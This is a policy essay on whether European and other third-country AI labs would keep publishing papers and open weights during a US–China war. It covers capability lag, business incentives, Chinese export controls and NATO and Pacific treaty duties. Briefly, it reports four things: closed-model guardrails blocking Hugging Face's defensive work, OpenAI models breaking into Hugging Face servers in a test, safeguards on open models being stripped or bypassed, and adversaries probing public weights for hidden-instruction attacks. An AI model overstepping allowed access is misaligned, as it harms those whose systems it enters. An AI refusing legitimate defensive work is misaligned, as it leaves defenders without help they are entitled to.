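# Whether AI labs in Europe and other third countries would keep publishing during a US–China war

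## What it would mean to keep publishing

Researchers at companies and universities that develop artificial intelligence post papers describing their methods. Some companies also release open weights, the trained parameters of a model, which anyone can download, run and modify. American companies build the most capable models but mostly sell access to them rather than release the weights. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A smaller group of developers elsewhere also publishes, including the Paris company Mistral and a public consortium in Switzerland.

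A war between the United States and China could end much of this publishing, because both governments might treat advanced AI like weapons research and forbid its publication. Labs in third countries (any country other than those two) would then either keep publishing or join allied secrecy, in which governments aligned with the United States withhold AI research or weights when it does. Continuing to publish can mean several things, since a lab may well keep up one kind of release while dropping another.

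### Papers, code, recipes and weights

An opponent gains more from a release that leaves it less work to do. Its engineers can learn from a paper that a method works and roughly how, but they still have to write the software, gather the data and pay for the training. Published code saves them the programming. A training recipe, meaning the data, how the developers filtered and mixed it, and the settings they used at each stage, saves them much of the trial and error. If they have the weights, they can skip the training altogether.

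Training an AI model is expensive, while using a finished one can cost very little by comparison. Mistral trained its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors for roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The research institute Epoch AI had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attack the Firefox browser on isolated computers. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* also puts China's share of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States. A country short of chips saves a lot by using a model that someone else has paid to train.

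Whether weights or papers help an opponent more depends on how strong its own labs are. An armed group or a small state without strong labs can do far more with a model than with a paper. But China's labs already produce open-weight models at least as good as any European one, and they have the staff to turn a published idea into a product. A French paper showing how to get more training out of each chip might help them more than the weights of a French model weaker than their own.

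Developers who call a release "open" usually withhold the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla reports that the Swiss consortium released weights, data and training code together. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that without the code and data, outsiders can adapt a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

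### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs its model as a service can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Anyone can then keep a copy, share it, and run it on private machines that no one monitors.

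Safeguards inside the model do not survive well either. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of versions with the safety training deliberately removed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, an American competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of other open models.

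If a government at war ordered a lab to stop publishing, the order would affect only future models, because anyone who had downloaded the lab's earlier releases would still have them. The same is true of papers, which is one reason the timing of any closure would matter so much.

### Partial closure

Between full publication and silence lie several halfway positions, and labs already use most of them in peacetime.

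A lab can delay publishing a model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A lab can go further and stage the release, first offering the model through a service it can monitor and publishing the weights later, as Mistral did with Large 4 in October 2026. It can also publish the model but not the methods used to make it, which is already normal practice. Other options are to attach a restrictive licence or to publish only models that the lab has since surpassed.

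Some of these steps would deny an enemy much more than others. A two-week delay denies very little unless defenders use the time to repair their systems. A licence denies even less. Özcan and colleagues recount that Chinese military users allegedly used Meta's open models even though Meta forbids military use, and a US company would find it still harder to enforce a licence in China during a war. Omitting methods protects what a lab knows about training, but not the model's capabilities. Holding a model back until it is a year old comes close to closure, since better ones may be freely available by then. Özcan and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That would deny an enemy as much as closure would, provided no verified user leaked the weights.

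A lab could say in wartime that it remained committed to openness even though it had stopped publishing anything of military interest. A fair test is whether it still releases the weights of models close to its best within a few months of finishing them, or papers with enough detail for others to repeat the work. A university may still publish such papers while a company in the same city no longer releases such weights.

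### Which countries, and which war

France, the United Kingdom and Canada are allies of the United States through NATO, and Japan and South Korea are allies through separate treaties. The Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, are partners without a mutual-defence treaty. Switzerland is neutral. These differences matter because Washington can appeal to an ally's commitments, has to bargain with a partner, and would be asking a neutral country to take sides.

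The kind of war matters at least as much, and three cases cover most of the range:

- A short blockade of Taiwan. Chinese forces cut off the island, American forces contest the blockade, and the crisis ends within weeks or a few months.
- A long war in Asia. The United States and China fight for a year or more, perhaps with Japan and South Korea drawn in, and Europe does not join.
- A general war, in which an enemy attacks European or Canadian territory.

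France, Britain and Canada would be fighting too in a general war, and would have their own military secrets to protect. In a blockade or a war confined to Asia, they would mostly be deciding whether to protect another country's secrets.

### The argument for closure

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes an argument similar to the case for expecting third-country labs to stop publishing. It describes a "securitized world" in which Washington and Beijing share their best models only with a trusted circle. Other advanced economies "must pick a patron to stay in the game", and they gain access partly by proving they can protect model weights. A war would be the most likely way for such a world to arise. Applied to a war, the argument that third-country labs would stop publishing has five premises.

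1. Washington closes its own research and wants its allies to follow. This would be false if the US government let American labs go on publishing, or closed them without asking anyone else to do the same.
2. Allied governments agree. A government that refused a direct request, or that went on paying for open models during the war, would be a counterexample.
3. Those governments have the legal power to act. The premise fails wherever a country's export and emergency laws leave published research alone, or where new powers would take longer to pass than the war lasts.
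4. Where governments are unwilling, Washington can compel their labs through US law or other leverage. To refute this, one would have to show that a lab can train, host and publish a model without anything Washington controls, or that Washington would judge the cost of using its leverage too high.
5. Labs' own reasons to publish are too weak to resist. Labs that kept publishing under comparable pressure, at real cost to themselves, would count heavily against it.

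Either a willing government with the necessary powers (premises 2 and 3) or American compulsion (premise 4) is enough to bring about closure. Showing that the French government would refuse is therefore not enough to defeat the argument, because one would also have to show that the US government could not compel Mistral directly. Premise 5 matters most when the pressure stops short of a legal order, since few companies defy one. In a general war, an attacked government might impose secrecy without American prompting, so closure could happen even if premise 1 were false.

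The argument could also hold for model weights but not for papers, because a government can watch a handful of companies with large clusters of chips far more easily than thousands of academics.

Peacetime policy offers little support for premise 1. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it by September 2026. Hedlin argues that a ban would leave the world market to China, and he wants the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on American open-weight models instead. He also reports that some AI safety experts expect a ban soon. Nobody knows how a president would weigh these considerations once fighting began, but the commercial argument for openness would surely count for less.

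### How far behind open models are

How much this matters depends on the capability lag, the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models released four months before it. The other tests required a model to attack a simulated company network from start to finish, with no active defenders. On these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI trusts the network result less, because it had fewer networks than short tasks and because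 a stalled attack does not show whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry through a long plan. It also thinks the open models are slightly more capable than its tests showed.

Others have measured the lag in different ways. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in the same month. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, scored the newer GLM-5.3. For general ability there is an average from Epoch AI and a more recent snapshot from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

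| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from timing. The lag shrinks on the day a strong open model appears and then grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. All these figures compare models the public can use. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag is probably longer.

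If the lag holds steady at *L* months, a model published in month *t* of a war would match the closed frontier of month *t* − *L*. With a lag of four to seven months, everything published during a three-month blockade would match what closed models could do before the blockade began. Defenders with access to those closed models would have had the length of the lag to find and fix their own weaknesses, which is why AISI treats it as preparation time. In a two-year war, open models released in the second year would have abilities that closed labs had developed during the fighting.

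The lag would probably grow, because American labs would have strong reasons to hide their best work. Other labs would then have less to learn from, and would find it harder to catch up by training their models on the answers of stronger ones.

How much a third-country release would help China also depends on how good China's own models are. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the index that Raschka used, including any from France or Canada. While that lasts, a third-country release would add little to the general ability already available to China's military, although it might still help Russia, Iran or a criminal group. If China also stopped publishing, a French model could become the best one anyone could download.

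AI Frontiers concludes that a narrow lag weakens the case for secrecy, since keeping a model secret achieves little if others soon reproduce it and give it away. But Washington could read the same fact as a reason to press its allies harder not to publish, because secrecy at home is more useful when the followers are secretive too. Which reading prevails depends largely on Chinese labs. As long as they publish models as strong as Mistral's, the United States gains very little from stopping Mistral from publishing.

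## Which labs and universities publish, and what they gain

How hard a lab resists pressure to stop publishing depends partly on what it would lose by stopping. Most publishers outside the United States and China are either companies, which release models to win customers, or public institutions, which publish because that is much of their purpose.

### The main publishers

Mistral is the best-known company. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with two researchers from Meta. The company released its first open model later that year (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

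Abu Dhabi funds two institutions that publish AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, has released Falcon models since 2023. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. It built the first version in 2025 on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and K2 Think V2 in January 2026 on a model it had trained itself.

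In September 2025, the Swiss technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus, publishing its weights, data and training code together. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than Mistral's flagship.

Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses, and Mila, the Montreal institute founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which mainly publishes papers. South Korea's government runs a contest to produce national models and gives contestants computing power. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, whose entry reused a component of Qwen. Japan's Sakana works largely on combining existing models. It publishes papers and code, and sells products based on them.

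Britain has many AI researchers but no independent developer of open language models on Mistral's scale. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Stability AI is best known for image models.

The table gives one open release from each. Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell what they download.

| Publisher | Open release | Licence | Main funders |
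|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Large 4, October 2026 | Free, except for companies that sell model hosting | Investors and customers |
| MBZUAI (UAE) | K2 Think V2, January 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Abu Dhabi government |
| TII (UAE) | Falcon-H1R, January 2026 | TII's own, with rules on use | Abu Dhabi government |
| EPFL, ETH Zurich and partner (Switzerland) | Apertus, September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Swiss public funds |
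| Cohere (Canada) | Command A, March 2025 | Non-commercial use only | Investors and customers, with federal support |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | A.X K1, around New Year 2026 | Apache 2.0 | The company, with state support |
| Sakana (Japan) | Research code | Varies | Investors, including Nvidia and Japanese banks |
| Stability AI (UK) | Stable Diffusion 3.5, October 2024 | Free below $1 million in annual revenue | Investors and customers |

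Mistral, a company, makes the most capable model in the table, but public institutions publish the fullest accounts of how to train one. A government that wanted to keep finished models from an enemy would therefore start with Mistral. If it cared more about training methods, it would have to focus on universities.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Customers could send it requests over the internet but could not download it. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised the weights for 27 October. Three days into the preview, Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "coming soon", according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral published both on 29 October, two days late.

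Mistral Large 4 has about one trillion parameters and uses roughly 52 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. It reads text and images in prompts of up to a million tokens. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a German report on the release. A compressed version needs four high-end chips. Anyone can download the model, but running it requires data-centre equipment, owned or rented.

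The table compares it with three Chinese open-weight models. The first three rows are percentages published by Mistral. The last row is in points and comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding by typed commands) | 41 | 40 | 31 | 21 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of finished code) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
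| Cyber Index (finding and repairing flaws) | 51 | 36 | 57 | 41 |
| Intelligence Index v5 (general ability) | 26 | 32 | 32 | – |

Large 4 leads narrowly on the two coding tests and trails on general ability. The best closed model scored 59 on the Intelligence Index, more than twice Large 4's score. DeepSeek's model and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro both beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index, although Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cyber. Large 4 did tie for first on one of the index's tests, in which a model must find, reproduce and patch memory errors in real programs.

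The index is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.3 scored only 36% on it but built working attacks on Firefox for Epoch AI.

Mistral Large 4's coding lead lasted six days, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. KIberblick gives the Kimi model's Terminal-Bench score as 67%. This supports the earlier point that stopping Mistral from publishing would deny China very little while Chinese labs continue to publish. Large 4 would matter more to an opponent as the base for a specialised coding tool, or if Chinese labs stopped publishing.

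Mistral used the three weeks between preview and publication mainly to improve Large 4. It continued reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the approaches that work, and this raised the model's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%. Early testers wanted more control over how long the model reasons, and the company added two faster modes, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The share of malicious cyber requests that the model refused rose from 95% to about 97% in Mistral's own tests.

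According to KIberblick, Mistral acknowledged noticing during the preview that the model might make it easier to attack other people's systems. It published the model anyway and said it would strengthen the safeguards over the following months, but those changes will not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Mistral's staged release gave outsiders a more capable model than the one it had previewed, and the 23-day delay was short compared with a capability lag of four to seven months. In a war, such a delay would matter because it would give the government time to intervene, which it wouldn't have if the lab published without a preview. For three weeks, the French government could see a finished model in use, knew roughly when the weights would come out, and could still have asked Mistral to hold them back.

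### How giving weights away pays

Free weights earn no direct revenue, but they help a company recruit staff and sell other things. Researchers who publish build a reputation that they can take to their next job, and many prefer an employer that lets them. Two of Mistral's founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, benefited from this after they co-wrote Meta's paper on LLaMA, the model that started much of the open-weight movement.

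Publishing also encourages adoption. An engineer can try a free model without asking for a budget, and once a team has built software around it, switching takes time and money. An essay in Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese telecoms companies used to enter many countries. The weights cost the recipient almost nothing, but they are little use without chips, hosting and technical help, which the supplier can charge for.

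Mistral sells several of these. It charges $0.70 per million tokens sent to Large 4 and $2.10 per million the model generates, about half the list price during the preview. In an August 2026 post, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, the company offers customers a choice between processing in Europe and in the United States, a premium tier with guaranteed availability, and custom models trained on a client's own data. It also asks large companies to make multi-year commitments to buy computing capacity that Mistral will build.

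A cloud company could download the free weights and undercut Mistral's own service. To prevent this, the licence requires companies that sell access to models as a service, and their affiliates, to buy a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Anyone else may use, modify and redistribute Large 4, even commercially. For example, a bank can run it internally for free, and a software company can build it into a product.

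KIberblick notes that the boundary is unclear for products that let customers write almost any prompt. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts small hosts less, requiring a separate agreement only from groups with more than $20 million in revenue.

Finally, publishing attracts customers who worry about losing access to a model. In June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was now the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. He argued that nobody can cut off a model once its weights are public. Mistral sells this as sovereign AI, which a country or customer can run and control without a foreign government's permission.

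That demand is real, but it supports public release less strongly than Stock suggests. Having the weights on its own machines protects a bank, and Mistral could deliver them under a private contract. Mistral reports that most of its customers already run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. With public weights, other companies can also maintain the model if Mistral fails or comes under orders, outside experts can inspect it, and a customer who arrives after a ban can still find a copy. But a private copy would be good enough for many buyers, so in wartime Mistral could stop publishing weights and keep much of this revenue.

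Another reason to want open weights is that closed models may refuse defensive work. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. Defenders in a war would often face the same problem, and their governments might want them to have a capable model that nobody else could restrict.

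### Why universities publish

Academic researchers publish because their careers depend on it. A doctoral student needs a thesis, which most universities make public. Hiring and promotion committees judge candidates by their papers and citations. Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever publishes it first, so a researcher in Montreal who holds back a result for a year may lose the credit to someone in Singapore.

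Public funders also encourage open publication. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme requires the researchers it funds to make their peer-reviewed papers free to read as soon as they are published, and Britain's main research funder has a similar rule. But these rules leave room for withholding a result on security grounds, so a professor who agreed to keep a training method secret would lose some credit without necessarily breaking the terms of a grant.

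If American AI research became secret, European researchers would face fewer competitors for public credit, since Americans on secret projects could not claim it. But they would also lose co-authors and referees, and some would want to join the secret work. Most would still have a career incentive to publish, because a university cannot easily promote someone for results its committee is not allowed to read.

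Universities could keep publishing papers much more easily than model weights. Few can afford to train a large model, and those that do, such as EPFL and MBZUAI, depend on a government for the computers. Switzerland could end the Apertus line of models by giving its supercomputer time to other projects, without forbidding anyone to publish.

### If American and Chinese labs both stopped

A war could also make publishing more attractive. If American and Chinese labs both withheld their new models, anyone who wanted an up-to-date open model would have to get it from a third country. The labs and universities still publishing would gain users and influence just as Washington was asking them to stop.

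Chinese open-weight models would leave a large gap. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to the models they choose, these models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models, so the share among banks or ministries is probably lower. In *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues nevertheless expected the spread of Chinese models to change which countries depend on whom for AI.

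All this assumes that China would stop publishing, but its government has both encouraged openness and considered restricting it. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and that the options included a ban on public release. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts both events and concludes that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve.

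Observers disagreed about whether Chinese labs would keep releasing open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that people had been predicting closure since January 2025 while "the open releases have kept coming". Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thought China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

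The Chinese government published draft export controls on 16 October. They would add 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Five provisions matter most for open models:

- Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, falls outside the controls, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.
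- The draft would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.
- It would restrict models above two trillion parameters, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.
- Future open-source releases could qualify for automatic licences.
- Foreigners could go on using Chinese models through apps and online services without any licence. A copy installed on foreign machines could need one.

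The last provision is awkward for customers who want sovereign AI, because it may restrict access that a Chinese company cannot switch off while leaving access that it can switch off unrestricted. Papers are treated less strictly, at least those already published.

In its current form, the draft does not end open releases of Chinese AI. According to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and received permission for open-source release within a week. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

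Even so, another CNAS piece, by Vivek Chilukuri, describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. A licensing system matters most in a crisis, because officials who approve every application in peacetime could start refusing them in the first week of a war without a new law. China would still have reason to hesitate, since stopping the releases would give up some of its influence in developing countries. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* shows that official plans repeatedly promise to help those countries build up their AI.

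The June 2026 order is a small test of how the market reacts when one side restricts access. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and a model from the city of Rio de Janeiro came out after it, but they aren't evidence that the order prompted new models, because a model takes months to plan and train and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The order did give open-weight developers a selling point, which Stock was using to promote Large 4 when he spoke to Nolan in October.

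Some of the benefit also went to China. In August, Mistral began offering GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so customers who wanted European hosting could use a Chinese model. If Chinese labs had also been closed, Mistral would have had to meet that demand with its own models.

But the scarcity argument has three weaknesses. The first is that the last Chinese releases would still be available, and GLM-5.3 already outscores Large 4 on general ability. A third-country lab would gain little until its models surpassed them, which might take longer than a short blockade.

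A scarcity of open base models would also reduce the supply of new open models from third countries. Developers who adapt Qwen or GLM would have no new base to work from. MBZUAI has already trained its own base, and Mistral and the Swiss consortium train from scratch, so they could continue. Others would have to fund full training runs or keep adapting older models.

The third weakness is that Mistral gives its weights away partly because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek do, and a customer who can download a Chinese model for free will not pay much for a French one. If those competitors disappeared, demand for European models would rise and Mistral could charge for every copy, so it would gain more by keeping its weights private. A publicly funded project like Apertus would have more reason to stay open than a company would, since the Swiss consortium behind it has no licence fees to gain by closing.

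### Reasons to close

Some companies have restricted their models in peacetime. Mistral offered the first version of Mistral Large only as a service in 2024, released the second for research use, and did not release the weights of Medium 3 in 2025. It then published Large 3 under Apache 2.0. The licence for Large 4 is stricter because hosts must pay a fee.

In 2023, TII dropped a royalty demand and put Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0. A few months later, it released the much larger Falcon 180B under a licence that required hosting companies to get separate permission. Stability AI, which once released image models with few limits on commercial use, now charges larger businesses.

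These changes show that the companies treat openness as a business decision, which they review with each model. The changes are weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a security request, because a hosting fee costs a competitor money but would not stop an army from using a downloaded copy.

Larger models cost more to train, which gives labs more reason to keep them closed. Stock told Nolan that Mistral had trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The company now hopes to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, a hundred times as much. Investors who pay for that will want a return, and free copies of a model earn no revenue.

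But the same expansion could strengthen the case for open weights. A company that rents out computing power gains when more people have a good model to run on it, whoever made the model, and that is one reason for Mistral to host GLM-5.2. If renting capacity became Mistral's main business, free models would help sell that capacity, but the company would have more reason to withhold its models if they brought in most of its income.

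Defence work may matter more than either. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to Mistral's models and software. Mistral also has a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and AI. Mistral can find customers outside Europe too. In its release post for Large 4, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, praises the model partly because Booz Allen can adapt it to its own missions.

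A company with a military contract can still publish the weights of its general models, because the ministry can train them further on secret data and keep the result on its own computers. Booz Allen's praise suggests that some military customers value open weights for the same reason banks do.

There is a technical argument for keeping the weights private, though. An enemy with the public weights can search on its own machines for inputs that make the model fail, such as hidden instructions in a document, and some of them will also work on the secret military version. The risk is greater the more closely the military version resembles the public one. A ministry that came to depend on Large 4 could reasonably ask Mistral to keep the next model private, or at least to train the military version separately.

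A defence contract also gives the French government influence over Mistral without a new law. Officials could make a larger order conditional on a delay in publication, and Mistral might agree if the order was worth more than the customers it expected to attract with free weights. An academic group with permanent staff and no military contract would be much harder to persuade this way.

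## What alliances require of their members

Premise 2 of the argument for closure is that allied governments would agree to withhold research alongside Washington. One reason to believe this is that treaties already oblige them to help the United States, and secrecy would be a form of help. But the duties to fight, to consult and to keep secrets come from different texts, and different events trigger them. A government might have to consult Washington about Taiwan without having to fight there, and it could send warships while its universities kept publishing.

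### The duty to fight

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one NATO member in Europe or North America as an attack on all of them. Each member must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary" (United Nations, 1949). France, not the United States, would therefore decide whether to restrict Mistral's models or help only in other ways, such as by sending ships.

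Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty, as published on NATO's website, covers attacks on members' territory in Europe or North America, on Turkey, and on members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers attacks on members' forces, ships and aircraft when they are in or over those places, the Mediterranean or that part of the Atlantic.

A Chinese attack on the American bases in Guam would not trigger NATO's Article 5, because Guam is in the Pacific, outside the area the treaty covers. The same is true of Hawaii, which became a US state ten years after the treaty was signed. Taiwan is not a NATO member, and American ships sunk off its coast would also be outside the area. NATO had no duty to respond when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in 1982, for the same reason.

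A war over Taiwan could still spread into the treaty area, for example if a missile hit Alaska or California. NATO's members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could also trigger Article 5, so a Chinese operation that shut down American power stations might be enough, but the members would have to decide that at the time.

NATO members have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States asked its allies for eight kinds of help, including more intelligence, access to ports and airspace, and radar aircraft to patrol American skies. None of the eight restricted what allied scientists could publish. The United States had no obvious research to suppress in that war, so the case is weak evidence about a war with China, but it shows that members can honour Article 5 without restricting publication.

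The European Union has its own mutual defence clause, Article 42.7 of the EU Treaty, which requires members to aid a member that suffers armed aggression on its territory "by all the means in their power". This wording is stronger than NATO's. The United States can't invoke the clause because it is not an EU member. The clause also allows for the neutrality of countries such as Ireland and Austria.

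America's Pacific treaties cover much more of a likely war with China. ANZUS, the 1951 treaty with Australia and New Zealand, applies to attacks in the Pacific on a party's territory, forces, ships or aircraft, though the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986. The 1960 treaty with Japan applies only to attacks in territory that Japan administers, including attacks on American bases there. The 1953 treaty with South Korea applies to attacks in Pacific territory that either country administers.

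| Treaty | Attack on Guam or Hawaii | Attack on US bases in Japan | Attack on US ships near Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty | No | No | No |
| EU Treaty, Article 42.7 | No | No | No |
| ANZUS (Australia) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US–Japan | No | Yes | No, unless in Japanese waters |
| US–South Korea | Yes | No | No |

A "yes" in the table does not specify what kind of help a member must give. All three Pacific treaties commit each party to act against the common danger in line with its own constitutional processes, and none of them mentions research.

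The United States has no mutual-defence treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It calls the UAE a major defence partner, and it signed a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia in November 2025, but neither arrangement obliges them to join a war against China. US influence over Abu Dhabi's labs comes mostly from its agreement to supply the UAE with chips.

### The duty to consult

Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires members to consult whenever one of them thinks a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. The geographic limits in Article 6 do not apply to these consultations, so Washington could bring a war over Taiwan to NATO and ask every member to restrict its AI labs. The members would have to discuss the request but would not have to agree to it. NATO decides by consensus, so France alone could block a common policy.

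American diplomats would probably also cite Article 3, which commits members to maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack, through their own efforts and mutual aid. They could argue that giving an enemy the alliance's best models weakens that capacity. A French official could answer that open models strengthen Europe's defences, because armies can inspect them and run them without anyone's permission. The article is too general to settle the dispute.

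### Secrets received and secrets discovered

Governments that share classified information first agree on how to protect it. The United States has such agreements with dozens of individual countries, and NATO's members have a collective one. The terms are much the same in each. The sender marks a document with a level of secrecy, and the recipient must protect it about as well as its own secrets of that level, use it only for the agreed purpose, and get the sender's consent before passing it to a third country.

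All these duties begin when one government gives information to another. If the US National Security Agency gave France a secret method for training models on fewer chips, France would have to protect it. But if researchers in Paris discovered the same method independently, the agreement would not require France to classify their work. A separate NATO agreement on technical information for defence purposes likewise covers information that governments share with each other.

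Receiving secrets from an ally can restrict a lab's own research. Suppose Washington briefed Mistral's engineers, through the French government, on a secret way to make models better at finding software flaws. The engineers could not publish the method. They would also have trouble publishing later work on the same subject, because they would need to show that none of it came from the briefing. Some academics avoid classified work for this reason, and a lab that wanted to stay free to publish might do better to decline the briefing. Declining would be harder for a company competing for defence contracts.

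### The 1960 agreement on inventions

NATO members have one treaty that obliges a government to impose secrecy at an ally's request, the *Agreement for the Mutual Safeguarding of Secrecy of Inventions relating to Defence*. It dates from September 1960, and Britain published it in 1962. Finland, which joined NATO in 2023, has since published it in its own treaty series.

The agreement solved a problem for inventors. When a government made a patent application secret, it usually also stopped the inventor from applying abroad, because a foreign patent office would publish the invention. The inventor then lost protection in every other country. Under the agreement, an American inventor can apply in France as follows:

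1. The inventor applies for a patent in the United States, and the US government makes the invention secret in the interests of national defence.
2. The US government decides whether to let the inventor apply in France. It can refuse.
3. If it allows the application, either it or the inventor asks France to protect the secret. An inventor who asks must prove that the secrecy order and the permission exist.
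4. France imposes secrecy on the application. The preamble explains that a government in this position "should not be free to refuse". France may first require the inventor to give up any claim to compensation for the secrecy.
5. France lifts the secrecy only when the United States asks it to. Washington must give six weeks' notice of its intention to lift its own order and consider any objections.

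A member can leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it must keep protecting the secrets it has already received. A government that gave notice on the first day of a war would therefore still be bound throughout a short blockade.

The agreement would cover few AI releases. It applies to inventions in patent applications, and researchers who post a paper or weights have usually not applied for a patent on them. Weights may not be patentable anyway, because they are a file of numbers and European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such. If Mistral did apply for a patent, and filed first in France, the French government would be the one entitled to ask its allies to keep the invention secret.

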